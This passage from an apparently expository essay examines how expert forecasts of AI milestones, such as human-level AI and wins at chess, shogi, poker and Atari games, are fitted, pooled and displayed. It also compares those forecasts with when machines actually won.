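Here t is the number of years from now, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The shape k controls whether the probability comes early or builds up slowly, and the scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis. A computer searches for the k and θ that make the squared errors as small as possible:

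(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

A respondent who sees a 10% chance every year would answer 1, 7 and 22 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. These answers are easy to fit with a gamma curve. Setting k = 1 and θ = 9.5 gives probabilities of 10%, 52% and 90% at those three dates.

The researchers then average the curves year by year. If n people's curves give probabilities F₁(t), F₂(t), …, Fₙ(t) for year t, the pooled probability is their sum divided by n. The researchers find the year in which the pooled curve crosses 50%, which is the date newspapers quote.

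The combined curve gives the two question formats equal weight. In the 2023 survey, the two groups' dates for human-level AI were 17 years apart. The combined curve crossed 50% after 24 years, when the fixed-probability group's curve was as far above 50% as the fixed-year group's was below it.

Grace and colleagues correctly call this crossing point a median, but the term is easy to misread. It is the median of the pooled curve, which is the mean of the respondents' curves, not the median of their individual 50% years. For all Atari games in the 2016 survey, the median answers in both formats were a 50% chance within ten years, but the reported pooled figure is 8.8 years. The fitting may account for some of the gap, but averaging probabilities can produce a gap by itself.

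### Three experts and three methods

Suppose three experts forecast when a program will beat the champion at some game. Each is certain it will happen within a given period and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. The three periods are the next 10, 30 and 100 years, so the experts' 50% dates are 5, 15 and 50 years away.

One can average the experts' probabilities for each year, as in ESPAI, or average the years at which their curves reach each probability. One can also take the middle probability for each year, which produces the median curve.

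| Method | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 2.1 years | 11.5 years | 70 years |
| Median curve | 3 years | 15 years | 27 years |
| Averaging years | 4.7 years | 23.3 years | 42 years |

After 11.5 years, the first expert is certain that the program has won, the second gives it a 38.5% chance and the third 11.5%, so the mean is 50%. The first expert influences the early part of this pooled curve most, because that expert's probability climbs ten percentage points a year while the third's climbs one. After ten years, the first expert has reached 100% and can't raise the average any further. The second expert reaches 100% after 30 years. From then on, only the third expert raises the average, by a third of a percentage point a year, so the pooled curve doesn't reach 90% until year 70.

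The second expert's probability is between the other two experts' probabilities in every year until all three reach 100%. The median curve is therefore the second expert's curve, and it would not change if the third expert had said 1,000 years.

Averaging the years at which the experts reach 50% gives (5 + 15 + 50)/3, or 23.3. The same calculation at every probability gives a straight line that reaches 100% after 46.7 years, the mean of 10, 30 and 100. A single expert who spread their belief evenly over 46.7 years would give the same line.

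Averaging probabilities gives the widest curve because it counts disagreement between experts as uncertainty. The variance of the pooled date is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates. In this example, those are about 306 and 372, so more than half of the total comes from disagreement, and the standard deviation is 26 years. Averaging years gives a curve about as wide as a typical expert's, with a standard deviation of 13.5 years. Both methods give the same mean date, 23.3 years from now.

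Averaging years gives a more precise result, but the precision can be false. For example, one expert's forecast might be a bell curve centred on the start of 2030 and another's a bell curve centred on the start of 2040, each with a standard deviation of two years. Both experts then give the period from the start of 2034 to the start of 2036 about a 2% chance. Averaging years produces a bell curve centred on the start of 2035 with the same standard deviation, which makes that period the most likely two years, with a 38% chance.

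Averaging their probabilities keeps both humps and gives the period a 2% chance. The 50% date is still 2035, but it is unstable because it falls in the almost flat part between the humps. If 100 experts were split evenly between the two views and four moved from the late view to the early one, the 50% date would move from 2035 to about 2033.

### Does the gamma curve distort the answers?

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but seldom through three. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance of a win within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% only within 200, perhaps because the problem may be very hard. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 35 years. By year 200 it is practically at 100%, which counts as an error of only ten percentage points in a least-squares fit. Moving the curve closer to the third point would cause larger errors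 at the other two, so the third answer has practically no effect on the fit.

If this respondent had written "never" for the 90% date, the fitted curve would be the same. It would put the chance at nearly 99% within 50 years, even though the respondent would think it will never reach 90%. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a report on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the gamma curve assumes the milestone will certainly happen eventually, which not every respondent believes.

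Adamczewski found the same pattern when he refitted the 2023 answers. When a gamma curve could not match all three points, it tended to match two well and miss the third badly, and the missed point was always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which made the odds 777 times as high as the respondent's. He judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, although the typical fit was acceptable.

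He tried two remedies. One was to replace the squared error with the log loss,

−Σ [pᵢ log F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − F(tᵢ))],

which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. The other was to use more flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points. Both represent individual respondents better, but neither made much difference to the pooled curve. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The averaging must be part of the reason, since with 1,000 respondents, a curve that is ten percentage points too high moves the pooled probability by only a hundredth of a point.

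This result applies to large samples. The 2016 StarCraft forecast is based on 24 people, so a single fit ten points too high raises the pooled probability by 0.4 points. That is still small, but several bad fits in the same direction could shift the forecast date noticeably.

### Mean or median of the curves

The choice between averaging probabilities and taking the median curve mattered much more in Adamczewski's reanalysis. He compared the two methods for human-level AI, the automation of all occupations, and four particular jobs. In every case the median curve was steeper than the mean curve. It was lower at first, giving later dates, and then rose above the mean.

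An independent survey of AI researchers and the public shows the same pattern. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the mean probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2025 was 12%, while the median was 1%. For 2050 the two nearly agreed, at 52% and 50%, but for 2070 the mean was 62% and the median 70%. The mean is higher than the median for the early date because a minority gave high probabilities, and lower for the late date because a minority gave low ones.

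These are three of the pooled results that Adamczewski gives for the 2023 data.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (human-level AI), averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In the last row, he also merged the two questions and used his flexible curves instead of gamma curves, so it differs from the others in three ways. The change of curve makes little difference, and merging can't explain the 80% date. Averaging the probabilities from both questions with equal weight would have produced a curve that crossed 80% between 2110 and 2843, but the median curve crosses it in 2103.

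The year 2843 results from averaging probabilities when some people are very sceptical. If a fifth of the curves stay near zero for centuries, the average can't get much above 80% in that time, even if everyone else is certain. The median curve isn't affected by how sceptical those people are. Adamczewski prefers the median curve, but mainly for convenience, and describes his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

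Zhang and colleagues fitted gamma curves as before, but combined them by taking the median of everyone's shape parameters and, separately, the median of everyone's scale parameters. The resulting curve was steeper than the average of probabilities, but for human-level AI it crossed 50% at nearly the same date, 2060. When they applied the method to the 2016 answers about games, the two methods' dates were further apart.

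| Milestone, 2016 answers | 50% date, averaging probabilities | 50% date, median shape and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | mid-2019 | mid-2020 |
| Poker | start of 2020 | mid-2021 |
| All Atari games | early 2025 | late 2033 |

For Atari, the experts' forecast shifts by more than eight years depending on how the same answers are combined. The median respondent's date for an even chance is mid-2026, which is much closer to the date from averaging probabilities.

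Taking the median shape and the median scale separately can produce a curve that doesn't resemble the typical respondent's. Suppose one person's curve has shape 1 and scale 10, a second has shape 10 and scale 1, and a third has shape 10 and scale 10. The mean of a gamma curve is its shape times its scale, so the first two people expect to wait ten years on average and the third expects 100. But the median shape and median scale are both 10, so the pooled curve is the third person's. Nobody has published a check of whether this happened with Atari.

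Zhang and colleagues had planned to average probabilities but switched to median parameters after seeing evidence that these were more accurate. They also thought the method was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and less likely to pull the pooled probabilities towards the middle. Part of that evidence comes from Tidwell's 2017 dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, which tested ways of fitting and combining curves on questions about when something would happen. Tidwell found that a few judgements per person are enough to build an accurate curve. Of the tests described here, this is the closest to forecasting when a machine will win, but its questions had to be settled before the dissertation was finished, so it can't show how the methods perform on dates decades away.

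### The geometric mean of odds

An ordinary average of probabilities barely changes when one expert's forecast moves from "very unlikely" to "almost impossible". In Adamczewski's example, one expert gives 1% and another 10%, so the mean is 5.5%. If the first expert instead gives 0.1%, a tenth as much, the mean only falls to 5.05%.

Some forecasters recommend averaging odds instead. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99. The pooled odds are the geometric mean of the n experts' odds:

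pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

For 1% and 10%, the product of the odds is 1/891, its square root is about 1/30, and the pooled probability is 3.2%. For 0.1% and 10%, the pooled probability is 1.0%. The second pair now gives a much lower forecast, which is appropriate if the expert who said 0.1% has good grounds for it. If that expert is overconfident, the geometric mean gives the mistake too much influence.

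The geometric mean of odds is unusable when people answer 0% or 100%. The odds for 0% are zero, so one such answer makes the product zero, even if 1,000 other people say 90%. The odds for 100% are infinite, so one such answer makes the pooled probability 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. For the three experts above, the pooled probability would reach 50% after about nine and a half years and 100% after ten, although the second and third experts give probabilities of only 33% and 10% for ten years.

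Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%. For others, the fitted curves are numerically indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in most years. Rounding is also biased towards 100%, because ordinary software can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

Adamczewski tried limiting the extremes, for example by counting probabilities below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%. The result depends heavily on the limit, which the analyst has to choose, so he doesn't recommend the method for headline figures. He found that with limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary average of probabilities. In effect, the ESPAI procedure treats any forecast below 10% or above 90% as no more extreme than those limits. He finds that odd in a survey that asks for the 10% and 90% dates.

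### Which method scores better?

Statisticians discussed how to combine probability curves long before anyone applied the methods to AI. Averaging probabilities, with equal or unequal weights, is known as the linear opinion pool, after a 1961 paper by Stone. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) calls averaging probabilities "vertical" and averaging years, prices or other quantities "horizontal", after the direction of the averaging on a graph of the curves.

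The main theoretical objection to the linear pool is that it doesn't preserve calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Taylor and Meng report that, according to Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters gives a curve that is too wide, because their disagreement adds to a spread that was already right. Averaging quantities always gives a lower variance than averaging probabilities. But if each forecaster is overconfident, averaging quantities preserves the overconfidence, while averaging probabilities partly corrects it.

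Median curves fall between these positions. Hora and colleagues (2013) found that the median of calibrated forecasts is also too wide, but less so than the average of probabilities. They also proved that taking the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of the years. Adamczewski saw this in the ESPAI data and suspected a theorem, but hadn't found a proof. With an odd number of experts, it holds because the median probability for 2040 is at least 50% if more than half of the experts give 2040 at least 50%. Those same experts reach 50% by 2040, so the median of the 50% dates is 2040 or earlier. The same argument works for any year and any probability.

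A trimmed pool drops some curves before averaging the rest. Jose and colleagues (2014) showed that removing the outermost curves makes the pooled curve narrower and removing the central ones makes it wider. An analyst can therefore choose which curves to remove when the pooled curve is known to be too wide or too narrow. In the three-expert example, removing the highest and lowest probability for each year leaves the median curve.

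Tests of whether to average probabilities or quantities have produced conflicting results. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantities worked better for surveys of professional economic forecasters, and Busetti (2017) found the same for quarterly growth and inflation. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, Busetti's result held when the individual forecasts had large biases. For electricity prices, averaging probabilities worked better in two studies and averaging prices worked better in a third. For wave heights, there was little difference between the two methods.

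Roger Cooke and colleagues looked at experts' judgements from many fields and found that averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate than averaging quantities. They warn against averaging quantities because it produces curves that are too narrow. The experts stated their uncertainty about particular unknown quantities, so this evidence resembles ESPAI more than inflation forecasts do.

When past results are available, analysts can use them to choose how to combine the curves. Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a sloping line, between horizontal and vertical, at the angle that would have scored best so far. One of their datasets contains weekly forecasts of Covid deaths in the United States. The curators of those forecasts switched from averaging quantities to taking medians in July 2020, and then to a weighted average in November 2021.

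Another approach is to give more weight to experts with better track records. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, used 6,864 estimates from 49 studies to compare five measures of accuracy. By four of the five measures, giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions beat weighting everyone equally. The study also found that a curve fitted to all but one of an expert's answers could not reliably predict the missing answer. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared a larger set of methods for combining experts' predictions. Most did better than a simple average or a median, but most also performed very similarly to one another.

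Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, looked for the rule for combining experts' answers that has the smallest worst-case error, assuming that each additional expert adds no more information than the one before. If n experts each report a median, the best rule gives their average a weight of 1/n and the midpoint of the possible range the remaining weight. If they report the 10% and 90% points, as in ESPAI, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than ignoring the experts and using the midpoint.

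This rule needs a range with a lower and an upper limit, but dates have no upper limit. Suppose two experts give medians of 10 and 20 years. If we assume the milestone must happen within 100 years, the rule gives 32.5 years. If we allow 1,000 years, it gives 257.5 years. The result also applies to a single best guess rather than a pooled curve.

### Forecasts of a single date

Most of these tests used quantities that forecasters predict repeatedly, such as next quarter's inflation or next week's deaths. But a machine beats the champion at a game for the first time only once, and the three-expert example shows how little we can learn about the methods from one such event. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a common score for a curve, adds up the squared gap between the curve and the truth over time, where the truth is 0% before the event and 100% afterwards. Lower is better, and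 for dates the score is in years.

| | Win in year 20 | Win in year 40 | Win in year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 6.0 | 15.6 | 44.9 |
| Median curve | 3.3 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Averaging years | 4.1 | 9.8 | 48.9 |
| Average of the three experts' own scores | 11.3 | 20.9 | 50.2 |

Each method scores best in one case. Lichtendahl and colleagues proved that averaging probabilities never scores worse than the experts do on average, and Taylor and Meng proved the same for averaging quantities. The median curve has no such guarantee, and it scores worse than the experts do on average if AI's win comes in year 80.

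The more basic reason the findings in favour of averaging quantities don't carry over to ESPAI is that inflation forecasts have no equivalent of "never". In ESPAI, a few enormous answers would dominate an average of years, as they do with single dates, so Adamczewski had to rule the method out. The remaining practical choices are averaging probabilities and the median curve. Cooke's evidence for averaging probabilities is mainly a comparison with averaging quantities, so it doesn't show whether the median curve is better.

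Comparing the two methods properly would take many milestones with known dates. ESPAI has 32 that go back to 2016, but judging only those that machines have already reached would favour whichever method gives earlier dates, because those milestones came early. A fairer test would also include the milestones not yet reached, and score the probability each method gave to each milestone being reached by now.

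## How far experts disagree, and how to show it

A median or a pooled curve doesn't show how much the experts differed. In the 1989 chess poll, the median was about 2000, but the answers ran from 1994 to "never". Researchers often add a bar or a shaded band to show the spread. Readers easily misinterpret these, because a bar can stand for three kinds of spread and looks the same in each case.

### Own uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

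A respondent's uncertainty is the range of dates that person considers possible. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060 is very uncertain, even if every colleague gives the same two dates. Disagreement is the spread between people's forecasts. Sampling error is how much the summary might have differed if other members of the same field had happened to answer.

A larger sample reduces the sampling error, but not the disagreement among experts or each expert's own uncertainty. The three experts from the previous section spread their belief evenly over the next 10, 30 and 100 years. If a third of a large field agrees with each of them, the central dates are 5, 15 and 50 years away, with a standard deviation of 19.3 years. If *n* people from this field respond, their mean central date has a standard error of 19.3/√*n*, which is 3.9 years for 24 people and 0.4 years for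 2,400.

The charts of the ESPAI forecasts for human-level AI show the same effect. The number of answers rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023, which by itself should make the 95% confidence band about half as wide. Grace and colleagues warn under the chart that the band narrowed because the sample grew, not because respondents' predictions converged.

Sampling error matters most when comparing two surveys. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was small. Between 2022 and 2023 the ESPAI date moved earlier by 13 years. Grace and colleagues tested that change among the people who answered fixed-probability questions, and it was clearly significant (p = 0.0001).

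### How much of the spread is disagreement?

As the previous section mentioned, the variance of a pooled curve has two parts. If expert *i* has a mean date *m*ᵢ and a variance *v*ᵢ, and *m* is the average of the mean dates, then

total variance = average of *v*ᵢ + average of (*m*ᵢ − *m*)².

The average of *v*ᵢ measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the average of (*m*ᵢ − *m*)² measures their disagreement. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the next *b* years has a mean date *b*/2 years from now and a variance of *b*²/12.

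| Expert's period | Mean date (years away) | Own variance | Squared distance from 23.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 | 8.3 | 336.1 |
| 30 years | 15 | 75.0 | 69.4 |
| 100 years | 50 | 833.3 | 711.1 |
| Average | 23.3 | 305.6 | 372.2 |

The total is about 678, and disagreement supplies 55% of it.

A group of experts who are all uncertain can have the same pooled curve as a group who disagree. Suppose 300 experts each spread their belief evenly over the next 30 years, and another 300 are each certain of a date, with the dates spaced evenly over the same period. Both pooled curves rise in practically the same straight line, and both distributions have a variance of 75.

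If the range of forecasts is wide mostly because each expert is unsure, the experts agree that the date is uncertain. Surveying more experts won't narrow the range, so a reader should plan for all of it or wait for new results from the game-playing programs. If the range is wide mostly because the experts disagree with each other, many of them must be wrong, and it's worth finding out why they differ. They may have interpreted the milestone differently, or some may know of a result that the others haven't seen. Their confidence also deserves less trust, since if 300 people are each certain of a different date, at most one of them can be right.

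This calculation is as sensitive to outliers as the mean is. Without the expert who allows 100 years, the total variance falls from 678 to 67 and the share from disagreement from 55% to 37.5%. The interquartile range is safer for the raw ESPAI answers because some of them were enormous.

### The bars in the milestone chart

In the best-known chart from the first ESPAI, in the 2017 preprint by Grace and colleagues, a circle marks the year the pooled curve for each milestone reaches 50%. A bar runs from the year the curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%, so it combines respondents' own uncertainty with their disagreement. According to the caption, the bars represent "the uncertainty of survey respondents, not estimation uncertainty".

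The bar shows the range of respondents' views, so its length would stay about the same if ten times as many people with the same range of views had answered. A reader who skips the caption will probably take the bar for a margin of error and conclude that a long bar means too few people answered.

The share of experts whose dates fall inside the bar also need not be half. If 300 experts all spread their belief evenly over the next 30 years, the bar runs from 7.5 to 22.5 years, although every one of them gives an even chance by exactly 15 years. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, half of the milestones should fall outside their bars, while a reader used to 95% intervals may expect nearly all of them to fall inside.

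Grace and colleagues drew these bars for the 2016 and 2023 editions but did not print the dates at their ends. Fitting a gamma curve to the published 2016 median answers in each question format, then averaging the two curves, gives rough bars of about 7 to 40 years for Go with a human's amount of practice, 3 to 9 years for StarCraft and 2 to 7 years for poker. The 50% dates come out at about 16, 5 and 3.7 years, reasonably close to the published 17.6, 6 and 3.6. The method ignores disagreement among people who saw the same format, so the real bars could be longer.

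No printed table gives the range of individual answers about games, but there are clues in two sets of published figures. The gap between the 2016 median answers for a 10% and a 90% chance shows roughly how unsure a typical respondent was. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 trimmed mean answers for a 50% chance and gave a confidence interval for the change.

| Milestone | Years between the median 10% and 90% answers, 2016 | Years nearer in 2023 than in 2022 (95% interval) |
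|---|---|---|
| Go, with a human's amount of practice | 16 | 1.6 (−1.6 to 4.7) |
| StarCraft II | 8 | −0.5 (−1.8 to 0.9) |
| Poker | 4.5 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.5) |
| Angry Birds | 4 | 0.2 (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| All Atari games, against professional testers | 10 | −0.4 (−2.7 to 1.8) |
| Half of Atari games, against novices | 8 | 1.6 (−0.4 to 3.6) |
| Unfamiliar computer game, at novice level | 10 | 2.4 (−1.5 to 6.3) |

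All seven intervals include zero, so sampling error alone could explain the change for any of these games.

The width of an interval depends on how many people answered and how much they disagreed. If about the same number of people answered for each game, we can roughly compare the disagreement by comparing the widths. The interval for Go is 6.3 years wide and the one for Angry Birds is 1.7, so the answers about Go were probably between three and four times as spread out as those about Angry Birds.

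In 2016 a typical respondent was about as sure about poker as about Angry Birds, but the later interval for poker is almost three times as wide. This may be because a few respondents counted Pluribus's 2019 win and answered zero, while others gave dates years away.

### Shading the middle half of the curves

For the chart of human-level AI, Grace and colleagues calculated the confidence band by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the pooled curve. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the band contains the middle 95% of the results for each year. They also plotted a random selection of individual respondents' curves behind the band to show roughly how much people differed.

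Adamczewski would leave out the bootstrap band and instead shade the middle half of the individual curves. He is far more confident about this change than about his preference for the median curve. He argues that a large survey measures the average very precisely, so the band shows almost nothing a reader needs to know, and that casual readers may mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

Treating the mean's confidence interval as the range of expert opinion would greatly understate disagreement on the 2023 survey's fixed-year question. At least 15% of respondents gave human-level AI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years, and at least 15% gave it 95% or more, so the middle 70% of answers spanned 85 percentage points. The standard deviation of percentages can't exceed 50 points, so if half of the 1,714 respondents saw this format, the 95% confidence interval for their mean was at most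 about 7 points wide.

Adamczewski chose the middle half of the curves because a wider band would be uninformative. One covering 95% of the curves would fill nearly the whole chart. In his combined forecast for automating all tasks or occupations, the median curve reaches a 20% probability in 2048, when the middle half runs from 1% to 60%. It reaches 80% in 2103, when the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

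His argument is weaker for the game questions, which had far fewer answers. With 24 responses, as for StarCraft in 2016, the 95% interval for a mean probability could extend as much as 20 percentage points either side of the mean. A chart of that forecast should show both the middle half and the bootstrap band, labeled separately.

Adamczewski himself raises another objection, that part of the shaded range reflects the strong effect of how the question is asked, not disagreement among experts. For Go, the median date for an even chance was 8.5 years away in one format and more than 20 in the other. A purist could say that experts have no stable opinion to disagree about. Adamczewski replies that a usable result requires some merging, and that the original analysis also merged the two formats.

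The variance formula can roughly estimate how much of the spread could come from the question format. Suppose the central dates of people who see the same question have a standard deviation of 20 years, or a variance of 400. In 2023, the dates given for human-level AI differed by 17 years between the two formats. Merging two equal groups that far apart adds (17/2)², or about 72, to the variance, so the format would account for about 15% of the total variance.

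Merging the questions about tasks and occupations, as Adamczewski does, can add much more variance. In the fourth edition of ESPAI, the combined dates were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the same assumption, this 56-year gap adds 784, or two-thirds of the total variance. It would be better to shade the middle half separately for each version of a question, and to merge the versions only in an additional chart.

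### When the answers form two clusters

Suppose 20 people estimate the chance that a program will beat the best StarCraft players within five years. Eleven assume the program isn't allowed to issue commands faster than a human, and say 10%. The other nine assume no limit, and say 90%.

The mean is 46%, which suggests that the group is undecided, although nobody gave an answer close to it. The median is 10%, but it would rise to 90% if two people realised that the question sets no speed limit. Neither figure shows that the whole disagreement is about this missing speed limit.

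Adamczewski found clusters in the 2023 forecasts for automating all occupations. For 2080 and 2100, many fitted curves put the probability near zero and many others put it near 100%. He calls opinion "extremely polarised". The forecasts for human-level AI also varied widely, but never split so sharply into two groups.

The middle half of the answers can show a split that the median hides. If answers are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the middle half runs from 25% to 75%. A range wider than 50 points, such as the 10% to 90% in the StarCraft example, means that answers are more crowded towards the ends than in the middle.

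Careless wording can also suggest clusters of opinion that don't exist. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous maths problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. Taken literally, this means that everyone in each group gave the same figure. The figures are more likely to be quartiles, meaning that a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less. The middle half of the answers would then span 51 points, about the same as if all the answers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

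A histogram is the best way to show clusters. In a sentence, counts are enough, as in "11 of 20 respondents gave 10%, and the other 9 gave 90%."

### How to report a game forecast

Adamczewski advises against reducing a forecast to the year with a 50% chance. For a survey that collects probability curves, he recommends reporting two points on the combined curve, such as the years for 20% and 80%, along with the range of the middle half of respondents' probabilities for each year. He acknowledges that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because nobody in the survey was asked about 2048 or 2103.

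A survey that asks for single years takes less to report. The number of answers roughly indicates the sampling error, the range of the middle half of answers shows the disagreement, and the share of "never" answers shows how many people the year figures leave out. The question should appear in full, not as a label such as "Go" or "Atari". If respondents saw different formats, each format needs its own row.

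A report could summarize the eleven invented chess answers used earlier, counting "never" as the latest answer, like this: "The median answer from eleven respondents to the question below was 2000. The middle half of the answers ran from 1995 to 2010, and one person (9%) answered 'never'."

| Question as worded | Answers | Median | Middle half | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In what year will a program first win a public match of at least six games at tournament speed against the player who then leads FIDE's rating list?" | 11 | 2000 | 1995–2010 | 1 (9%) |

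## How the forecasts compared with what happened

Since experts made these forecasts, machines have beaten the best human players at chess, shogi and poker. Whether they have also done so at StarCraft and Atari games depends on how strictly one reads the question. As of 2023, they had not beaten the best players at Angry Birds.

In the table, the first result that roughly fits the wording counts under a loose reading. Under a strict reading, a result counts only if it meets every stated condition or shows clear superiority over the best players. A forecast was "too late" if the machine won before the forecast date and "too early" if it won after.

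| Game | Survey | Forecast | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1989 | Median about 2000, mean 2005 | Won 1997: 3 and 8 years too late | Won about 2010: 10 and 5 years too early |
| Shogi | 1996 | 2015 (Habu's answer) | Won 2013: 2 years too late | Won 2017: 2 years too early |
| Poker | 2016 | 2019 | Won 2019: right | No program has won the World Series itself |
| StarCraft II | 2016 | 2021 | Won 2018: 2½ years too late | Unmet in 2023: too early |
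| All Atari games, against professional testers | 2016 | 2026 | Won 2020: 6 years too late | Unmet in 2023 |
| Half of Atari games, against novices | 2016 | 2021 | Unmet in 2023: too early | Unmet in 2023: too early |
| Unfamiliar computer game, at novice level | 2016 | 2026 | Unmet in 2023 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Unmet in 2023: too early | Unmet in 2023: too early |
| Go, with a human's amount of practice | 2016 | End of 2024 | Unmet in 2023 | Unmet in 2023 |

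The 2016 forecasts are respondents' median estimates of when each milestone would have a 50% chance of having been met, counted from mid-2016. The 2023 assessments come from Alexander and from Levermore, who wrote his for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Newer systems may have met some of these milestones since.

Published accounts differ on whether experts expected machines to win first at poker or at Angry Birds. Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, gave three years for Angry Birds and four for poker, while Grace gave four for Angry Birds and three for poker. Both are right, but they used different figures. Lubin rounded the figures from the pooled curves, which Grace and colleagues put at 3 years for Angry Birds and 3.6 for poker. Grace gave the median answers of people who were asked for a year. The pooled curves also include answers from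 people who were asked for probabilities, which reversed the order. Their median chance of a win within ten years was 90% for Angry Birds but only 70% for poker.

### Chess: judgement against extrapolation

Deep Blue beat Kasparov eight years after the 1989 poll, while the median respondent had predicted it would take about eleven. Of the known forecasts, Hsu's was three years too early, Kaufman's two years too early, Hyatt's three years too late and Levy's seventeen years too late.

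These figures assume that the 1997 match settled the question. In his review *Crystal Balls*, Levy (1997) considered whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov and concluded only that it belonged among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. The poll asked when a program would be "able to defeat" the champion. The match showed that Deep Blue could do so, but not that it was the better player, which is how Whitley had understood the question. If we use Kramnik's date of about 2010 for when humans no longer had a chance, the median was ten years too early and Levy's 2014 was only four years too late.

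Levy's review also compares people's guesses with two extrapolations, one based on how many positions programs examined per second and the other on how much their playing strength rose each year. His own extrapolation from 1986 pointed to 1994, which was three years too early, while the poll's median was three years too late.

The ratings in Müller and Schaeffer's history suggest that a straight line gave too early a date because programs improved more slowly after the mid-1980s. Programs were rated about 2000 in 1970–1978 and 2500 in 1984–1989, a gain of roughly 40 points a year between the middles of the two periods. At that rate, they would have reached 2750 in about 1993. Instead, they gained only about 25 points a year and reached it in 1996–1997.

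The result also depends on which rating counts as champion level. Raising the target by 100 points delays the predicted date by two and a half years at the faster rate and by four years at the slower one. Extrapolation therefore still requires judgement, but the forecaster has to state the assumptions, and others can check them.

The date from Levy's line was three years too early, but the answer he gave in the poll three years later, 2014, was seventeen years too late. Hyatt's forecast also got worse. In 1993 he changed it from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020, which increased his error from three years to at least thirteen, although he had spent the four years between the two forecasts working on a leading program.

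Hyatt's reasons were sensible. In the newsgroup thread with Phelps, he described programs that applied good general rules in the wrong positions. One program's scoring gave a large bonus for a rook on the seventh rank, where a rook can usually attack pawns. The program kept its rook there even with no pawns to attack, until it was too late to use the rook where it was needed. Hyatt thought that programs with such crude knowledge might beat masters, but could not beat Kasparov or Karpov except by tactics.

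Hyatt also wrote that the tactics would become "nearly overwhelming" if Deep Blue could search 14 plies ahead, but he doubted that it could. Deep Blue did rely on very fast search. Hyatt had identified what could prove him wrong but gave it too little weight. If the milestone is dated to Kramnik's defeat instead, Hyatt's new range was right and his original forecast was ten years too early.

Four other newsgroup readers forecast when a computer would win a match or series. Three gave dates from 2003 to 2020, all later than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, and Rubin said "never". Wedding and Rubin were much more accurate about a single game. Both said 1996, and Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov that February before losing the match.

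### Shogi: when did the professionals lose?

Habu's forecast of 2015 was two years off, whether the right date is 2013, when programs beat professionals, or 2017, when Ponanza beat the Meijin. That is very accurate for a forecast made 19 years ahead, but it was one person's answer and could have been luck.

Professionals took years to recognise that programs had overtaken them. Kazuki Kimura (木村一基), a professional player, describes his experience in *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence"), a lecture from January 2018. He lost to a program in 2005, apparently in a handicap game, and expected to win if they played again. Programs were already better than humans at forced-checkmate problems, but in full games they played so badly early on that they seldom got to use that skill.

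In 2012 a program beat Yonenaga, the president of the shogi association. He had retired from competition and chose a very unusual opening, so other professionals learned little from the result. The next year programs won three games and lost one in a five-game series against active professionals. Kimura then thought programs and professionals were about equal.

Hiroyuki Iida, a shogi professional turned AI researcher, was much more confident in the programs. In a 2014 lecture that Kimura attended, he said that they could beat current professionals even after giving up a rook, one of the strongest pieces. Kimura wondered what he was talking about. In 2018, Kimura noted that Ponanza had won all its games in these events since 2013 and might already have been stronger than the professionals by then. He had not imagined that the professionals would stop winning so soon.

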